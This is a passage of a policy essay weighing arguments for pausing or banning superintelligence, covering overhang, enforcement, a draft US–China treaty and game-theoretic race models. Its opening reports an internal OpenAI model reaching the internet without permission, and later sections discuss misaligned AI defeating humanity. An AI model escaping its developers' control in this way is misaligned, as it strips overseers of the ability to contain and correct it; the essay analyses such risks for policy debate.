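One commenter asked why anyone should pause before there was evidence of danger, since nobody had yet built a deceptive or dangerous AI. The internal OpenAI model that reached the internet without permission in 2026 is that kind of evidence, and it weakens the case for the optimism of 2023. But OpenAI learned of the problem by building a stronger model, which supports Belrose's view of how researchers make discoveries.

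### The claim that work would move elsewhere

Belrose expected that a realistic pause would cover only some countries, because each state would gain a great deal by refusing to sign or by cheating. *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* lists ten likely consequences, nine of which concern how people would act. Illegal labs would rent computers abroad, and the least careful researchers would take jobs in countries that had not paused, where governments would invest heavily to get ahead. In the pausing countries, officials would slow safety research by requiring approval for it, and companies would exploit loopholes in the definition of a frontier model. People there would fight a culture war over when to end the pause, and their governments would quarrel over it too. Relations with the non-pausing countries would turn hostile, possibly to the point of war, and those countries' progress would create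 pressure to end the pause quickly. The tenth prediction, that enforcement would get harder as hardware became cheaper and smaller, is mainly about technology.

If a pause pushed AI work to other countries, the damage would depend on how far behind those countries are. One commenter called the time China would need to catch up crucial for judging any pause, and wished somebody knew what it was. Another argued that even a pause by the United States alone would gain time, because it was in the lead. If the AI Futures Project is right that a rival would need about a year to catch up, a six-month pause would use up half of the lead, and a pause of several years would lose it. Belrose's objection is therefore much stronger against a long partial pause than against the one the letter proposed, which had to include all key actors.

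The debaters also disagreed about historical precedent. According to *Pause For Thought*, Gerald Monroe argued that countries had built nuclear weapons despite the danger and would do the same with AI. David Manheim, who favored a moratorium, replied that treaties had limited the spread of those weapons, and cited the successful bans on human cloning and on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Afterwards he said Monroe had convinced him that a full moratorium was harder to achieve than he had argued. Nobody has been able to check Belrose's predictions directly, because no country has paused. The training delays that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in 2026 were too short and too narrow to show whether researchers would leave.

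### Overhang

An overhang is a stock of unused computing power or know-how that builds up during a pause and allows a sudden jump in AI capabilities when the pause ends. Belrose expected governments to restrict the training of models without stopping research on chips, because chips have so many other uses. Historically, the computing power a given sum buys has doubled every two and a half years. At that rate, developers could buy 16 times as much for the same money after a ten-year pause, and 256 times as much after twenty years. If they all used it at once, safety researchers would face systems far beyond anything they had studied.

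The same rate gives an increase of only about 15% after six months. Better algorithms would add to this. One study of image recognition found that the computing power needed for a given result halved about every nine months. If AI in general kept up that pace during a pause, the combined gain after six months would be about 80%. Companies might also stockpile chips and money. The jump would still be small compared with the one after a decade, so overhang is a much weaker objection to the letter than to a long pause that ends suddenly, where it is a serious concern.

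The size of an overhang depends partly on what companies and governments do. Chip prices may keep falling during a pause, but the number of chips companies buy will depend on whether they expect the pause to end soon. Governments could also lift the limits gradually. Belrose agreed that this would help but doubted that governments would manage it. She thought that even if they did, progress would then be faster than if there had been no pause.

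A commenter on *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* argued that a pause might never have to end suddenly if it set a high enough limit on the computation used in a training run. The commenter imagined that, without a pause, powerful AI would arrive in 2030 from a training run of 10^30 operations (single steps of arithmetic). GPT-4 had used about 2 × 10^25. A limit of 10^23, well below GPT-4, would be easy to evade and would let other countries overtake. A limit of 10^28 would mostly avoid these problems, and developers would still eventually reach powerful AI through better algorithms and more computing power spent on running the models. That progress would happen gradually under the limit, so there would be no sudden jump at the end. Since nobody knows the right level in advance, the commenter suggested starting at about 10^26 in 2023 and doubling it every year, which would reach 10^28 around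 2030.

Another commenter objected that a company could train a hundred separate models of 10^28 operations each and connect them, using 10^30 in total without breaking the limit. Someone replied that regulators could cap the number of runs near the limit per company, though a company might then use other companies to get around the cap.

Belrose had also pointed out that existing models get better when they can use more computing power to work through a problem. The "reasoning" models that developers have sold since late 2024, which are designed to do this, support the claim. A limit on training alone would therefore let capabilities keep rising. That would weaken the pause, but it would also reduce the jump in capabilities when the pause ended, because developers would already have used some of the gains.

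Her argument also assumed that progress would be gradual if nobody interfered. By 2026, this was no longer a safe assumption, and Anthropic had introduced its 14-day wait as a first step towards limiting the speed of recursive self-improvement. If progress could become sudden even without a pause, the chance of a jump after a pause is a weaker reason not to pause.

### A pause that nobody ends

Matthew Barnett, another participant summarized in *Pause For Thought*, worried that a pause might last far too long. He gave a 10 to 50% chance that legal restrictions with no fixed end date would delay advanced AI by more than ten years. Scientists soon lifted their moratorium on recombinant DNA, but the 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests above ground became a treaty five years later. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany suspended nuclear power for three months and then phased it out. Barnett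 thought a temporary pause on AI might also become long-lasting, because nobody knows how to prove that a system is safe, and fear of an overhang would make governments reluctant to lift the restrictions.

He also thought that maintaining such a pause for more than a few decades would probably require a worldwide police state. He estimated that the amount of computing power that might one day be enough to train human-level AI would cost about a million dollars at 2023 prices, and noted that the price of computation halves every two to three years. Even a ban that made hardware eleven times as expensive would lose its effect within about a decade. If better algorithms also halved the computing power needed every nine months, the ban would lose its effect in about two years. Governments would then have to monitor researchers and their publications as well as chip factories.

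Belrose refers readers to Barnett's essay in support of her case against pausing, but the two arguments concern different futures. A pause does not hold AI back for decades if most of the work moves to other countries. Opponents can fear both outcomes, but they have to divide the probability between them.

Alexander thought the fear of a world dictatorship was silly, because treaties usually fail because countries don't sign or keep them, and people would stop supporting a ban once it threatened their laptops. He was less sure that a pause would have to end. A century ago, he wrote, nobody would have believed that California could effectively stop people building houses without a police state. The possibility of a permanent pause mattered to him because he thought a world without AI was dangerous too. He put the chance that AI would destroy the world at about 20%, and the chance of death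 or severe decline within a hundred years without it at more than 50%. He still thought short, well-chosen pauses could help.

People who want slower progress rather than a ban can avoid some of these problems. *Deconfusing Pauses* argues that regulation and economic measures can slow AI without worldwide agreement, while a long moratorium would need unprecedented cooperation.

### Changing the assumptions about rivals

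The case against the letter uses more response premises than the case for it. The Future of Life Institute's letter needs five, and its answers to questions add two, about the labs' wish to stop and the time others would need to catch up. Belrose uses nine in her list of consequences alone, and she also assumes that states will refuse to join and that governments will leave hardware out of the limits and lift them clumsily. However, the institute's premises must all hold, because it asked for a pause that includes all key actors, while Belrose needs only enough of hers to hold for the harm to outweigh the gain.

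If every country joined, obeyed and lifted the limits slowly, most of the harm Belrose predicts would not happen. She could still argue that the pause might be a waste, because researchers would learn little and people would lose the benefits of AI during it. In a note she later added to her essay, Belrose says she would oppose even an enforceable worldwide pause, because the institutions needed to enforce it could lead to permanent tyranny. That is a prediction about how governments would use their power, so her claim that a pause would be harmful, not just wasteful, still rests largely on assumptions about behavior.

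If rivals kept racing, the pause could not happen as the letter described it, but a surgical pause could. *Pause For Thought* explains that a leader two years ahead could stop for almost two years just before its systems became dangerous, without anyone else's agreement. The leader would need to know how long its lead was and when the danger was close, and Alexander concedes that it might know neither.

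Manheim concluded from the debate that the two sides disagreed mainly about predictions and hardly at all about values. People who expected alignment to go well opposed a pause, and he thought the pessimists were in most cases open to evidence that particular systems were safe. People's beliefs about the technology thus largely determined which side they took, even though many of their arguments were about how governments and companies would behave.

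## A ban on superintelligence until it is shown to be safe

If people's beliefs about the technology largely determine which side they take, a strong enough belief might justify stopping without any assumptions about coordination. For example, if building superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, nobody would seem to have a reason to build it, whatever their rivals did. The arguments for banning superintelligence come closest to this position.

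### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence*, from October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only with "strong public buy-in" and broad agreement among scientists that the work will be safe and controllable. Unlike the 2023 letter, it names no existing model and sets no time period.

By July 2026 the statement had 71,390 signatures. The signatories listed in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) include the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, Barack Obama's former national security advisor Susan Rice, Steve Bannon, Prince Harry, and Daron Acemoglu, one of the two economists who modeled the gradual adoption of dangerous technologies. In a poll of Americans that the institute released alongside the statement, 64%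 wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the current lack of regulation.

The condition about scientific consensus concerns the technology, although somebody would have to decide when scientists agree. The condition about public buy-in rests on the value premise that people may refuse a risk to their lives even when experts think it is small. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed, said the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. But if nobody ever learns how to meet the conditions, the prohibition will be permanent, as Barnett feared of any pause without an end date.

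Dean Ball opposed this statement, though he later signed the July 2026 letter about building the means to slow down. Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* recounts Ball's argument that without global coordination somebody would build superintelligence soon after it became possible, and that a global body able to prevent this would itself be terrible. Scott Alexander replied that people can declare a goal first and work out the mechanism later. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, pointed out that campaigners called for a ban on child labor before anyone had defined "child" or "labor".

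Mowshowitz, who signed, thinks the statement's main use is to create common knowledge: people oppose a rush to superintelligence and also know that others oppose it. Common knowledge can be very valuable in a coordination game, because it reduces each side's doubt about the other, but it achieves nothing in a prisoner's dilemma. None of the prominent signatories Hardin names runs a leading AI company, so a developer can learn little from their signatures about what another developer will do.

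### Why Yudkowsky and Soares expect everyone to die

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), make the strongest claim about the technology in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) sets out their reasoning.

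The argument for a ban starts from how developers make AI. They use a training process that adjusts billions of numbers until the model performs well, rather than writing its behavior line by line, and nobody can tell from those numbers what the model will do. Training a system to succeed also makes it act as if it wanted things, as a chess program does when it defends its queen. The goals the system acts on may be far from what its developers intended. Evolution, for example, favored humans who survived and reproduced, but humans ended up craving ice cream.

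A superintelligence with strange goals would have little use for people, and Yudkowsky and Soares think it would easily defeat humanity in a conflict, since it could think thousands of times faster than a human and copy itself in minutes. Engineers would not get a second try, because they can safely test only systems that are too weak to kill everyone, and methods that work on those may fail on the first system that is strong enough.

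Kraus thinks the book leaves open how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned system would defeat humanity, and what people will do before such a system exists. Engineers can pause training to test a model, which nobody could do with evolution. Other AI systems could watch a dangerous one for signs of plotting. The argument about second tries also depends on a sharp break between systems that are safe to study and the first deadly one, and progress may be more gradual. Kraus thinks visible accidents could alarm people into acting, and OpenAI's training delay in 2026 gives this view some support.

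His objections are good reasons to doubt that catastrophe is nearly certain, but the risk could still be large. *Book Review* agrees with the book's thesis, except that it adds "probably" before "dies". That change matters a great deal for how rivals would behave.

### What near-certainty does to a race

Yudkowsky and Soares say that no country would reject a ban if it understood the threat, because its leaders don't want to die either (*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*). Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, makes the same assumption in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026), arguing that no country has an interest in AI that could wipe out humanity.

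The two-developer example supports much of this. At a risk of 95%, if the rival has stopped, racing is worth 5 points and stopping is worth 50. If the rival races, racing is still slightly better than stopping, at 3.5 points against 2. But stopping becomes the better choice once a developer believes the chance that its rival will stop is above about 3%, compared with 55% when the risk is 60%. At a risk of exactly 100%, a developer gains nothing by racing, whatever its rival does.

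How high the risk of catastrophe must be before a leader no longer wants to build superintelligence alone depends on the leader's values. If outcomes are compared with a world in which nobody builds it, a leader facing a 95% risk would want to build alone only if winning were more than 19 times as good as catastrophe is bad. At a 10% risk, the leader would hold back only if catastrophe were more than nine times as bad as winning is good. A leader who cares mostly about living longer might build even at 95%. On Bostrom's figures, a 5% chance of 1,400 more years gives an expected 70 years, more than the 40 that people have left if nobody ever launches. If the risk were falling quickly, that leader would do better to wait.

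A strong enough premise about the technology can nearly remove the need to trust a rival before deciding to stop, but survival still depends on what the rival does. If one developer stops and the other builds, everyone still dies with a probability of 95%. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. They think an agreement between the two countries that nobody enforced elsewhere would probably gain a couple of years.

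The rivals also have to believe in the danger, because they act on their own estimate of the risk, even if it is wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a reckless government might break a ban if it thought AI had a 95% chance of bringing wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. In the two-developer example, a developer facing a 5% risk prefers racing even to an agreement in which both stop.

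This requirement becomes harder to meet as more actors become able to build superintelligence. If ten governments could build it, and each independently had a 95% chance of being convinced and holding back, the chance that all ten would hold back is about 60%. The government most likely to go ahead is the one that most underestimates the danger. Evidence that every government can see would help, because it would tend to persuade them together.

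Anthony Aguirre, a cofounder of the Future of Life Institute, begins his chapter *How to not build AGI*, from Keep the Future Human, by supposing that people everywhere have come to see AGI as a profound danger that would take power away from whoever built it. Scher and colleagues judged that in mid-2025 neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to a halt. The argument from near-certain death therefore still depends on a premise about how rivals will respond, but the premise is now that they can be convinced of the danger rather than that they will keep a promise.

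### A duty to stop whatever others do

Someone can also think it wrong to build superintelligence even if stopping saves nobody. The executive director of PauseAI US, a campaign group, has argued that every actor has a moral duty not to advance dangerous capabilities, whether or not others refrain. The director's ideal is still a worldwide pause followed by agreed safety standards.

This argument passes the test completely, because the duty is the same whatever rivals do. It also rebuts a common excuse. According to Scher and colleagues, Elon Musk has indicated that he joined the race because he believed it would happen without him. If the duty exists, that belief does not release him from it, just as a person may not join a robbery on the grounds that the gang would manage without them.

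The duty supports an engineer who refuses to work on a dangerous model, a company that stops training, and a government that forbids its own companies to build superintelligence. It gives no reason to expect that these actions will make anyone safer. It also cannot justify forcing other countries to stop, which requires a claim about the harm they would otherwise do. The duty applies only if the technology is dangerous enough, so a developer who puts the risk at 1% could accept it and continue development.

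Governments may have a competing duty to protect their citizens. Some opponents of a unilateral pause argue that if the United States stopped early, China would close the gap, and neither country would then have time to slow down when the systems became dangerous. If they are right, a government that wants to minimize the risk should not stop alone, but a government that refuses to create the risk itself should stop anyway.

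The rival might instead feel less hurried and slow down too, or get so far ahead that it could be careful without losing its lead. The director of PauseAI US personally expects a unilateral pause to slow the whole world, because competitors would have no frontier research to imitate. The duty would stand even if this prediction about how research spreads proved wrong.

### The draft agreement

People who want to survive, and not just avoid blame, need everyone else to stop too. Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, have drafted the full text of an agreement meant to achieve this. They argue that even a 10% chance of extinction justifies it, so their case does not depend on the near-certainty that Yudkowsky and Soares claim.

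Their main limits are on the number of operations in a training run and the number of chips in one place. They measure chips against the H100, an AI chip made by Nvidia.

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with fewer than 10^22 operations | Free of oversight |
| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 operations | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it in writing, and it may use only methods on an approved list |
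| Training with more than 10^24 operations | Forbidden, with possible exemptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Further training of older models with more than 10^23 operations | Forbidden |
| Clusters with more computing power than 16 H100s (about $500,000 in 2025) | Only in declared facilities that inspectors can visit |
| Research towards superintelligence, or that would undermine the checks | Forbidden |

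Training GPT-4 took about 20 times as many operations as the upper limit allows. People could keep using it and the 50 to 100 other models that had exceeded the limit by mid-2025. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody can predict a model's abilities before training it.

The ban on research exists because a limit on computing power would not stay effective without it. Sixteen H100s running at full speed would take about two years to perform 10^24 operations, so a developer could not easily get around the limit with a cluster small enough to escape monitoring. But better algorithms have been cutting the operations needed for a given result to a third each year. After four more years at that rate, the same cluster could match the result in about nine days. Inspectors would check chips and data centers, as a later section describes. To detect banned research, governments would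 rely on interviews, informers and their own spies, and Scher and colleagues admit that a few researchers with ordinary computers might escape notice.

The United States and China would run the agreement through a council that acts only by consensus. This accommodates the two countries whose participation matters most, but it also lets either veto an inspection of its own sites, so each would have to rely on its own intelligence about the other. Any party with credible evidence of an attempt to build superintelligence could take "Protective Actions", such as cyberattacks or strikes on data centers, normally after trying sanctions and diplomacy. A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large clusters, and the others could still attack it if it resumed development.

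Enforcement gives a government that doesn't believe in the danger a different reason to hold back. In the two-developer example, a government that puts the risk at 5% expects 95 points from racing alone and 50 from stopping. If a failed attempt would leave it with 20 points after sanctions or an attack, it would hold back if it thought the others had more than a 60% chance of stopping it. The coalition could then deter this government without persuading it that AI is dangerous, but would still have to convince it that coalition members would find out and act in time.

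In November 2025, Scher and colleagues thought their draft agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately. They warned that once models could do much of the work of AI research, governments would have to control how people used existing models as well as limit training. Anthropic already uses its models for AI research, so an agreement signed now might need those more invasive controls.

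### Whether every ban must eventually fail

*Why I Think Pause is Impossible* objects more generally that if there is some chance of breakout every year, and that chance does not shrink towards zero, the probability that the ban survives forever is zero. The mathematics is correct, because the probability of surviving many years is the product of the probabilities of surviving each one, and this product stays above zero only if the yearly chances of breakout add up to a finite total.

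A ban does not have to last forever, though. The table shows how likely a ban is to last for a given time without a breakout.

| Yearly chance of breakout | 10 years | 20 years | 80 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 95% | 90% | 67% |
| 2% | 82% | 67% | 20% |
| 5% | 60% | 36% | 2% |
| 10% | 35% | 12% | 0.02% |

Suppose that launching superintelligence today would kill everyone with a probability of 95%, and that each year of research during a ban cuts the remaining risk by 5%. After 20 years the risk is 34%. If the yearly chance of breakout is 2%, and every breakout is fatal, humanity's chance of surviving both the ban and the launch is 44%, compared with 5% if it launches now. Even with a 10% yearly chance of breakout, the chance of survival is 8%. The objection that a ban would eventually fail is therefore weak for someone who thinks the present danger is extreme. If research achieved nothing,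 the ban would only postpone the catastrophe, but people would still gain those years.

Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that eighty years "might well be enough", noting that humanity has gone that long since the first atomic bomb without a large-scale nuclear war. But the danger of superintelligence lies in building it, so the closer comparison is with how many countries have acquired nuclear weapons. India, Pakistan and North Korea have tested them since the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. Three countries in 56 years is about 5% a year, and at that rate a ban on superintelligence would have roughly one chance in three of lasting 20 years. The rate might be lower for a technology that threatened to kill its makers, provided they believed it would.

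Enforcement also lowers the yearly chance of a successful breakout. If somebody attempts a breakout in 10% of years and the coalition stops four attempts out of five, that chance is 2%, and the ban's chance of lasting 20 years rises from 12% to 67%. Continued progress in algorithms raises the yearly chance. If it starts at 2% and grows by a tenth each year, the ban has only a 30% chance of lasting 20 years.

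The post answers that nobody could detect an attempt in time. Signs of a secret nuclear program appear gradually, but research towards superintelligence can look like ordinary AI work or safety research until it succeeds, and by then the winner may be too strong to punish. A commenter replied that chip factories and giant data centers are easy to see, and that governments could refrain from building the most advanced ones. The author agreed that this was better than monitoring software, but doubted that a limit on computing power would reliably limit capability. Scher and colleagues share some of that doubt, so they would restrict research as well.

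The post also claims that pausing is irrational however dangerous superintelligence may be. It uses a rule called minimax regret, under which people choose the option whose worst mistake would harm them least. A country that pauses might see a rival secretly win permanent control of the world, while one that cheats risks only a limited punishment, so under this rule it should cheat. This assumes that the winner would benefit. As the same commenter objected, a country that cheats and builds a system that kills everyone loses too. If that is the likely result, the worst mistake is to have raced when the rival would have stopped. The author conceded that winning would then be a gamble, but still thought that neither side could tell whether the other was cheating.

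The commenter also thought the ban would become harder to maintain as it succeeded, because superintelligence would be worth racing for again once research had made it safer. In the example where the risk starts at 95% and falls by 5% a year, it drops below 50% in about year 13. With the payoffs from the two-developer example, the two sides would then be in a prisoner's dilemma until about year 23, when the risk becomes low enough for both to prefer racing to a continued ban. Scher and colleagues suggest, as one condition for lifting the restrictions, a single development project under worldwide monitoring. Neither side could then win superintelligence for itself, but the rivals would have to trust each other just when cheating had become worthwhile.

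## Whether two rival states would pause out of self-interest

A ban on superintelligence would need to include at least the United States and China, and the standard objection is that a country that stops hands the lead to its rival. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this case in *Situational Awareness* (2024), in a passage that *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* (2026) quotes at length. He calls the hope for a safety treaty fanciful, because "being months behind on AGI could mean being permanently left behind". He thinks a country could break out of an agreement too easily, and that the incentive to race ahead, and the fear that the other side would do so, would be too strong for it to hold.

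James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, raised a similar objection in October 2025, after the Statement on Superintelligence appeared. Roussel and colleagues quote his warning that a moratorium would "delay innovation, empower bureaucracies, and hand an enormous advantage to China". As an example, the institute cited the Chinese company Alibaba, whose head had announced a plan to reach superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment.

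Both objections depend on assumptions about how states would respond to a pause. China gains from an American pause only if China keeps developing AI. If China paused too, Pethokoukis could still object to delay and bureaucracy, but his objection about China would no longer apply, however dangerous the technology was. The statement did not ask the United States to pause alone. Aschenbrenner goes further and predicts that both sides would break an agreement they had already made.

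Someone who says that America must race because China will is describing a coordination game. In a prisoner's dilemma, America would race even if it knew China had stopped, so China's behavior would not be the reason for its choice. Two published models calculate how dangerous the technology must be before the prisoner's dilemma turns into a coordination game. They give different answers on whether a state would ever hold back without any assurance about its rival.

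### When one racer endangers both sides

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organization RAND, describe two countries that each choose between a baseline course and an accelerated one, which gives less priority to reducing risk. They choose once, without seeing each other's choice, and exactly one of them will develop AGI first. The model has four quantities:

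- A is what the country that comes first receives.
- B is what the other country receives as the technology spreads.
- x is the chance that a country on the baseline course comes first when its rival accelerates. It is below 0.5, and if both make the same choice, each has an even chance.
- c is the cost of the added danger, such as misuse, loss of control or war. Both countries pay it if either accelerates.

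The table shows what one country can expect, with invented values of A = 100, B = 40 and x = 0.3.

| Choices | Payoff to one country | If c = 5 | If c = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both take the baseline course | 0.5A + 0.5B | 70 | 70 |
| It accelerates alone | (1−x)A + xB − c | 77 | 52 |
| It takes the baseline course alone | xA + (1−x)B − c | 53 | 28 |
| Both accelerate | 0.5A + 0.5B − c | 65 | 40 |

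Suppose the rival takes the baseline course. Accelerating raises a country's chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1−x, and coming first is worth A−B more than coming second. The country therefore gains (0.5−x)(A−B) by accelerating and pays c. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5−x)(A−B) > c.

In the example, the left side is 0.2 × 60, or 12. If c is 5, a country whose rival holds back gets 77 by accelerating and 70 by holding back, so it does better to accelerate. If c is 30, accelerating gets it only 52, so it prefers to hold back too, and the game is a coordination game.

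If one country accelerates, both lose c points whatever the other does. By accelerating too, the other country raises its chance of coming first from x to 0.5, which is again worth 12 points, and loses nothing more. It gets 65 points instead of 53 when c is 5, and 40 instead of 28 when c is 30. Mutual acceleration is therefore an equilibrium however large c becomes. A higher c only reduces the confidence each country needs that the other will hold back, and never to zero. In the example, holding back is the better choice when the chance that the rival will do the same exceeds 12/c, which is 40% if c is 30 and 10% if c is 120.

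As in the two-developer example, this changes if a second racer adds enough danger to raise the shared cost by more than 12 points. Katja Grace's analogy in TIME describes such a situation. A crowd stands on thin ice with riches on the far shore, and everyone could get there by walking carefully. But one person decides to sprint, reasoning that Bob might sprint anyway and would do it less carefully. The ice is more likely to break with two people running than with one. Abraham and colleagues list this added danger among the changes that would alter their game. They also mention that a hurried program might cause accidents and a public backlash, which would reduce the advantage of hurrying.

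The model's baseline is also closer to pacing than to a pause, because somebody always develops AGI and the two countries only agree to go carefully. Fear of losing makes that kind of agreement more tempting to break. If the loser got nothing instead of 40, the gain from accelerating past a careful rival would rise from 12 to 20, and a shared cost of 15 would no longer prevent a prisoner's dilemma. Under a complete halt that both sides keep, nobody builds AGI, so neither can come second. For that case, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* finds that the level of risk at which the prisoner's dilemma ends does not depend on how bad losing would be. A country that fears losing therefore has less reason to cheat on a mutual halt than on a mutual slowdown.

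### When the rival can respond

In reality, countries choose repeatedly. A second version of the RAND model reflects this by having them choose again in every round, with a fixed chance each round that AGI arrives. The two can agree to take the baseline course until either one accelerates, and from then on both accelerate.

This can sustain an agreement that would fail if the countries chose only once. Suppose c is 5, AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, and the countries' earnings in the meantime do not depend on their choices. A country that cheats gains its 12-point advantage only if AGI arrives before the rival responds, so the advantage is worth 1.2 points on average. Once the rival is racing too, the head start is gone but the shared loss of 5 points remains. A country therefore loses more than it gains by cheating, although the same numbers make a prisoner's dilemma in a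 single round. The agreement fails only if the chance of AGI arriving in a round is above 5/12, or about 42%.

A round represents the time a country needs to notice cheating and respond. The slower the monitoring and the closer AGI is, the greater the chance that a cheating country wins before its rival can respond. Aschenbrenner's claim that breakout is too easy implies that this chance would be high, because he expects an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI. The calculation above also favors the agreement by assuming that a cheating country keeps no lead once its rival responds. If months of hidden work gave a lasting lead, cheating would be more tempting.

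A country's gains before AGI arrives also matter. The agreement is easier to keep if careful development benefits a country more in the meantime than racing alone, and harder if the country that hurries sells more and arms itself faster. An agreement with a known last round fails, since both sides would cheat in that round and, expecting this, would cheat in the one before it, and so on back to the start. This is another reason to prefer a pause that ends when a condition is met to one that ends on a set date, at least when the two sides are in a prisoner's dilemma.

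### When one side's caution makes everyone safer

Roussel and colleagues find that a state could hold back out of self-interest even while its rival races. Their 2026 paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which published the statement calling for a ban. The formulas are in an appendix, so readers can check how the result depends on the assumptions.

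In this model, two states each either race towards superintelligence or pause, and one of them wins. A safe win is worth 1. The results depend mainly on four quantities:

- W, the winner's advantage, is how much worse it is to lose safely than to win. At W = 1 the loser gets nothing.
- C is the cost of losing control of a superintelligence. A catastrophe gives both states −C. At C = 0 and W = 1, a catastrophe is no worse than losing to the rival.
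- s is the chance that the winner's system is safe. It is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races. The paper bases this 15% risk on surveys of AI researchers.
- σ (sigma) stands for uncertainty about the technology. When it is low, a state that cuts corners is very likely to beat one that doesn't. When it is high, luck matters more.

The model has four possible outcomes. Both states may race, or each may pause regardless of what the other does. They may be in a coordination game. When one state is far enough ahead, the leader may pause while the other races to overtake it.

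Suppose two states are level, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1. If one races while the other pauses, the racer wins 82% of the time. Against a rival that has paused, racing raises a state's chance of a safe win from 50% to about 69% but creates a 12% risk of catastrophe, so racing is worthwhile only if C is below about 1.6. Against a rival that races, pausing lowers the chance of a safe win from 42.5% to 18%. It also lowers the risk of catastrophe from 15% to about 12%, because the paused state sometimes wins and its system is safe. Pausing is therefore worthwhile only if C is above about 8.9.

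The table gives these thresholds for two level states under three sets of assumptions.

| W | σ | Both race if C is below | Trust decides if C is | Each pauses whatever the other does if C is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.76 to 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.81 to 5.9 | 5.9 |

More uncertainty makes pausing more attractive because cutting corners achieves less. At σ = 0.2, a racer beats a paused rival 68% of the time, down from 82%. In the part of the first row where the decision depends on trust, a state must be 79% sure that its rival will pause to pause itself if C is 2, but only 20% sure if C is 5.

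The prediction that China will race anyway therefore affects a rational government's choice only when C is in the middle range. If C is 1, the government races even if it is certain that China has stopped. If C is 10, it pauses even if it is certain that China is racing. If C is 5, it could race or pause with the same technology and values, depending on what it expects China to do.

The RAND model has no range in which a country holds back regardless of what its rival does. Both countries suffer the shared harm as soon as either accelerates, so restraint by one side prevents none of it if the other is racing. In the model from Roussel and colleagues, by contrast, the danger depends on which side wins, so a careful state makes the world safer by sometimes beating a careless one.

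It can only do that if it keeps building. A state that "pauses" in this model still wins 18% of the time, even against a racing rival. If the state halted completely and had no chance of winning, its choice would not change the 15% risk from the rival's system, so no value of C would make halting alone worthwhile. The thresholds of 8.9 and 2.2 therefore support careful development alongside a reckless rival, but they do not show that a state would stop completely if its rival did not.

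The upper threshold also depends on the model's assumption about speed. The same number, 1−s, sets both the risk from racing and how much speed a racer gains. Doubling the risk to 30% in the first row lowers the threshold for a mutual pause from 1.6 to about 0.6, but raises the threshold for pausing regardless from 8.9 to about 21. A more reckless race is worse for everyone, but in this model it is also harder for a careful state to win. If recklessness saved less time than the model assumes, states would pause alone at a lower C.

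### Being ahead, and knowing it

The objection that China would win is much weaker if the United States is far ahead. Suppose σ is 0.1 and one state leads by enough to have an 88% chance of winning if both race or both pause. Under the formulas in the appendix, there is then no range of C in which the outcome depends on trust. Both states race if C is below about 1.4, and both pause if it is above about 3.6. In between, the leader pauses without needing a promise from anyone, and the other state races. Carlsmith calls such a pause "burning a lead". The leader still wins 62% of the time, and the risk of catastrophe falls from 15% to under 6%.

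The model treats the lead as fixed, but a slowdown would use it up. In a reply to Nate Sharpe's *What if we just…didn’t build AGI?* (2025), Carl Shulman compares an early American slowdown without a lasting agreement to NATO destroying all its nuclear weapons while Russia and China kept theirs. He opposes that kind of disarmament, though he favors treaties that reduce arsenals. He supports an agreement under which both governments restrain their companies, but he thinks a government would have to be much more convinced of the danger to restrain its companies if it faced foreign competition.

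Shulman also co-wrote an older model, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which explains why near-equality is so dangerous. In it, several teams race to build the first AI, and each decides how much safety to give up for speed. The danger can grow when more teams join and when they are more hostile to each other, especially if taking risks contributes more to success than skill does. Roussel and colleagues obtain two further outcomes, the coordination game and the leader that pauses while its rival races. They attribute these to two changes from the older model. States choose only between racing and pausing, and a catastrophe can be worse than defeat, whereas in the older model it could be no worse than losing to a completely hostile rival.

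*Racing to the Precipice* also finds that disaster can become more likely when teams know each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is level with its rival has more reason to cut corners than one that might be far ahead or far behind. Abraham and colleagues want the two countries to share information so that each can check that the other is keeping its word, but that is a different kind of information. Inspectors who confirm that a data center is idle help to keep an agreement in place, but if they also reveal that the rival is only weeks behind, they could give both sides a reason to break it.

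### Whether the winner takes everything

Aschenbrenner's objection assumes that a small lead would be decisive. In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that the case for racing rests on four assumptions: developers can build AGI soon, controlling it first would let a country dominate all others, a country's security depends on who gains that power, and rivals are racing or soon will be. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give several reasons to doubt that the first country to control AGI could dominate the rest.

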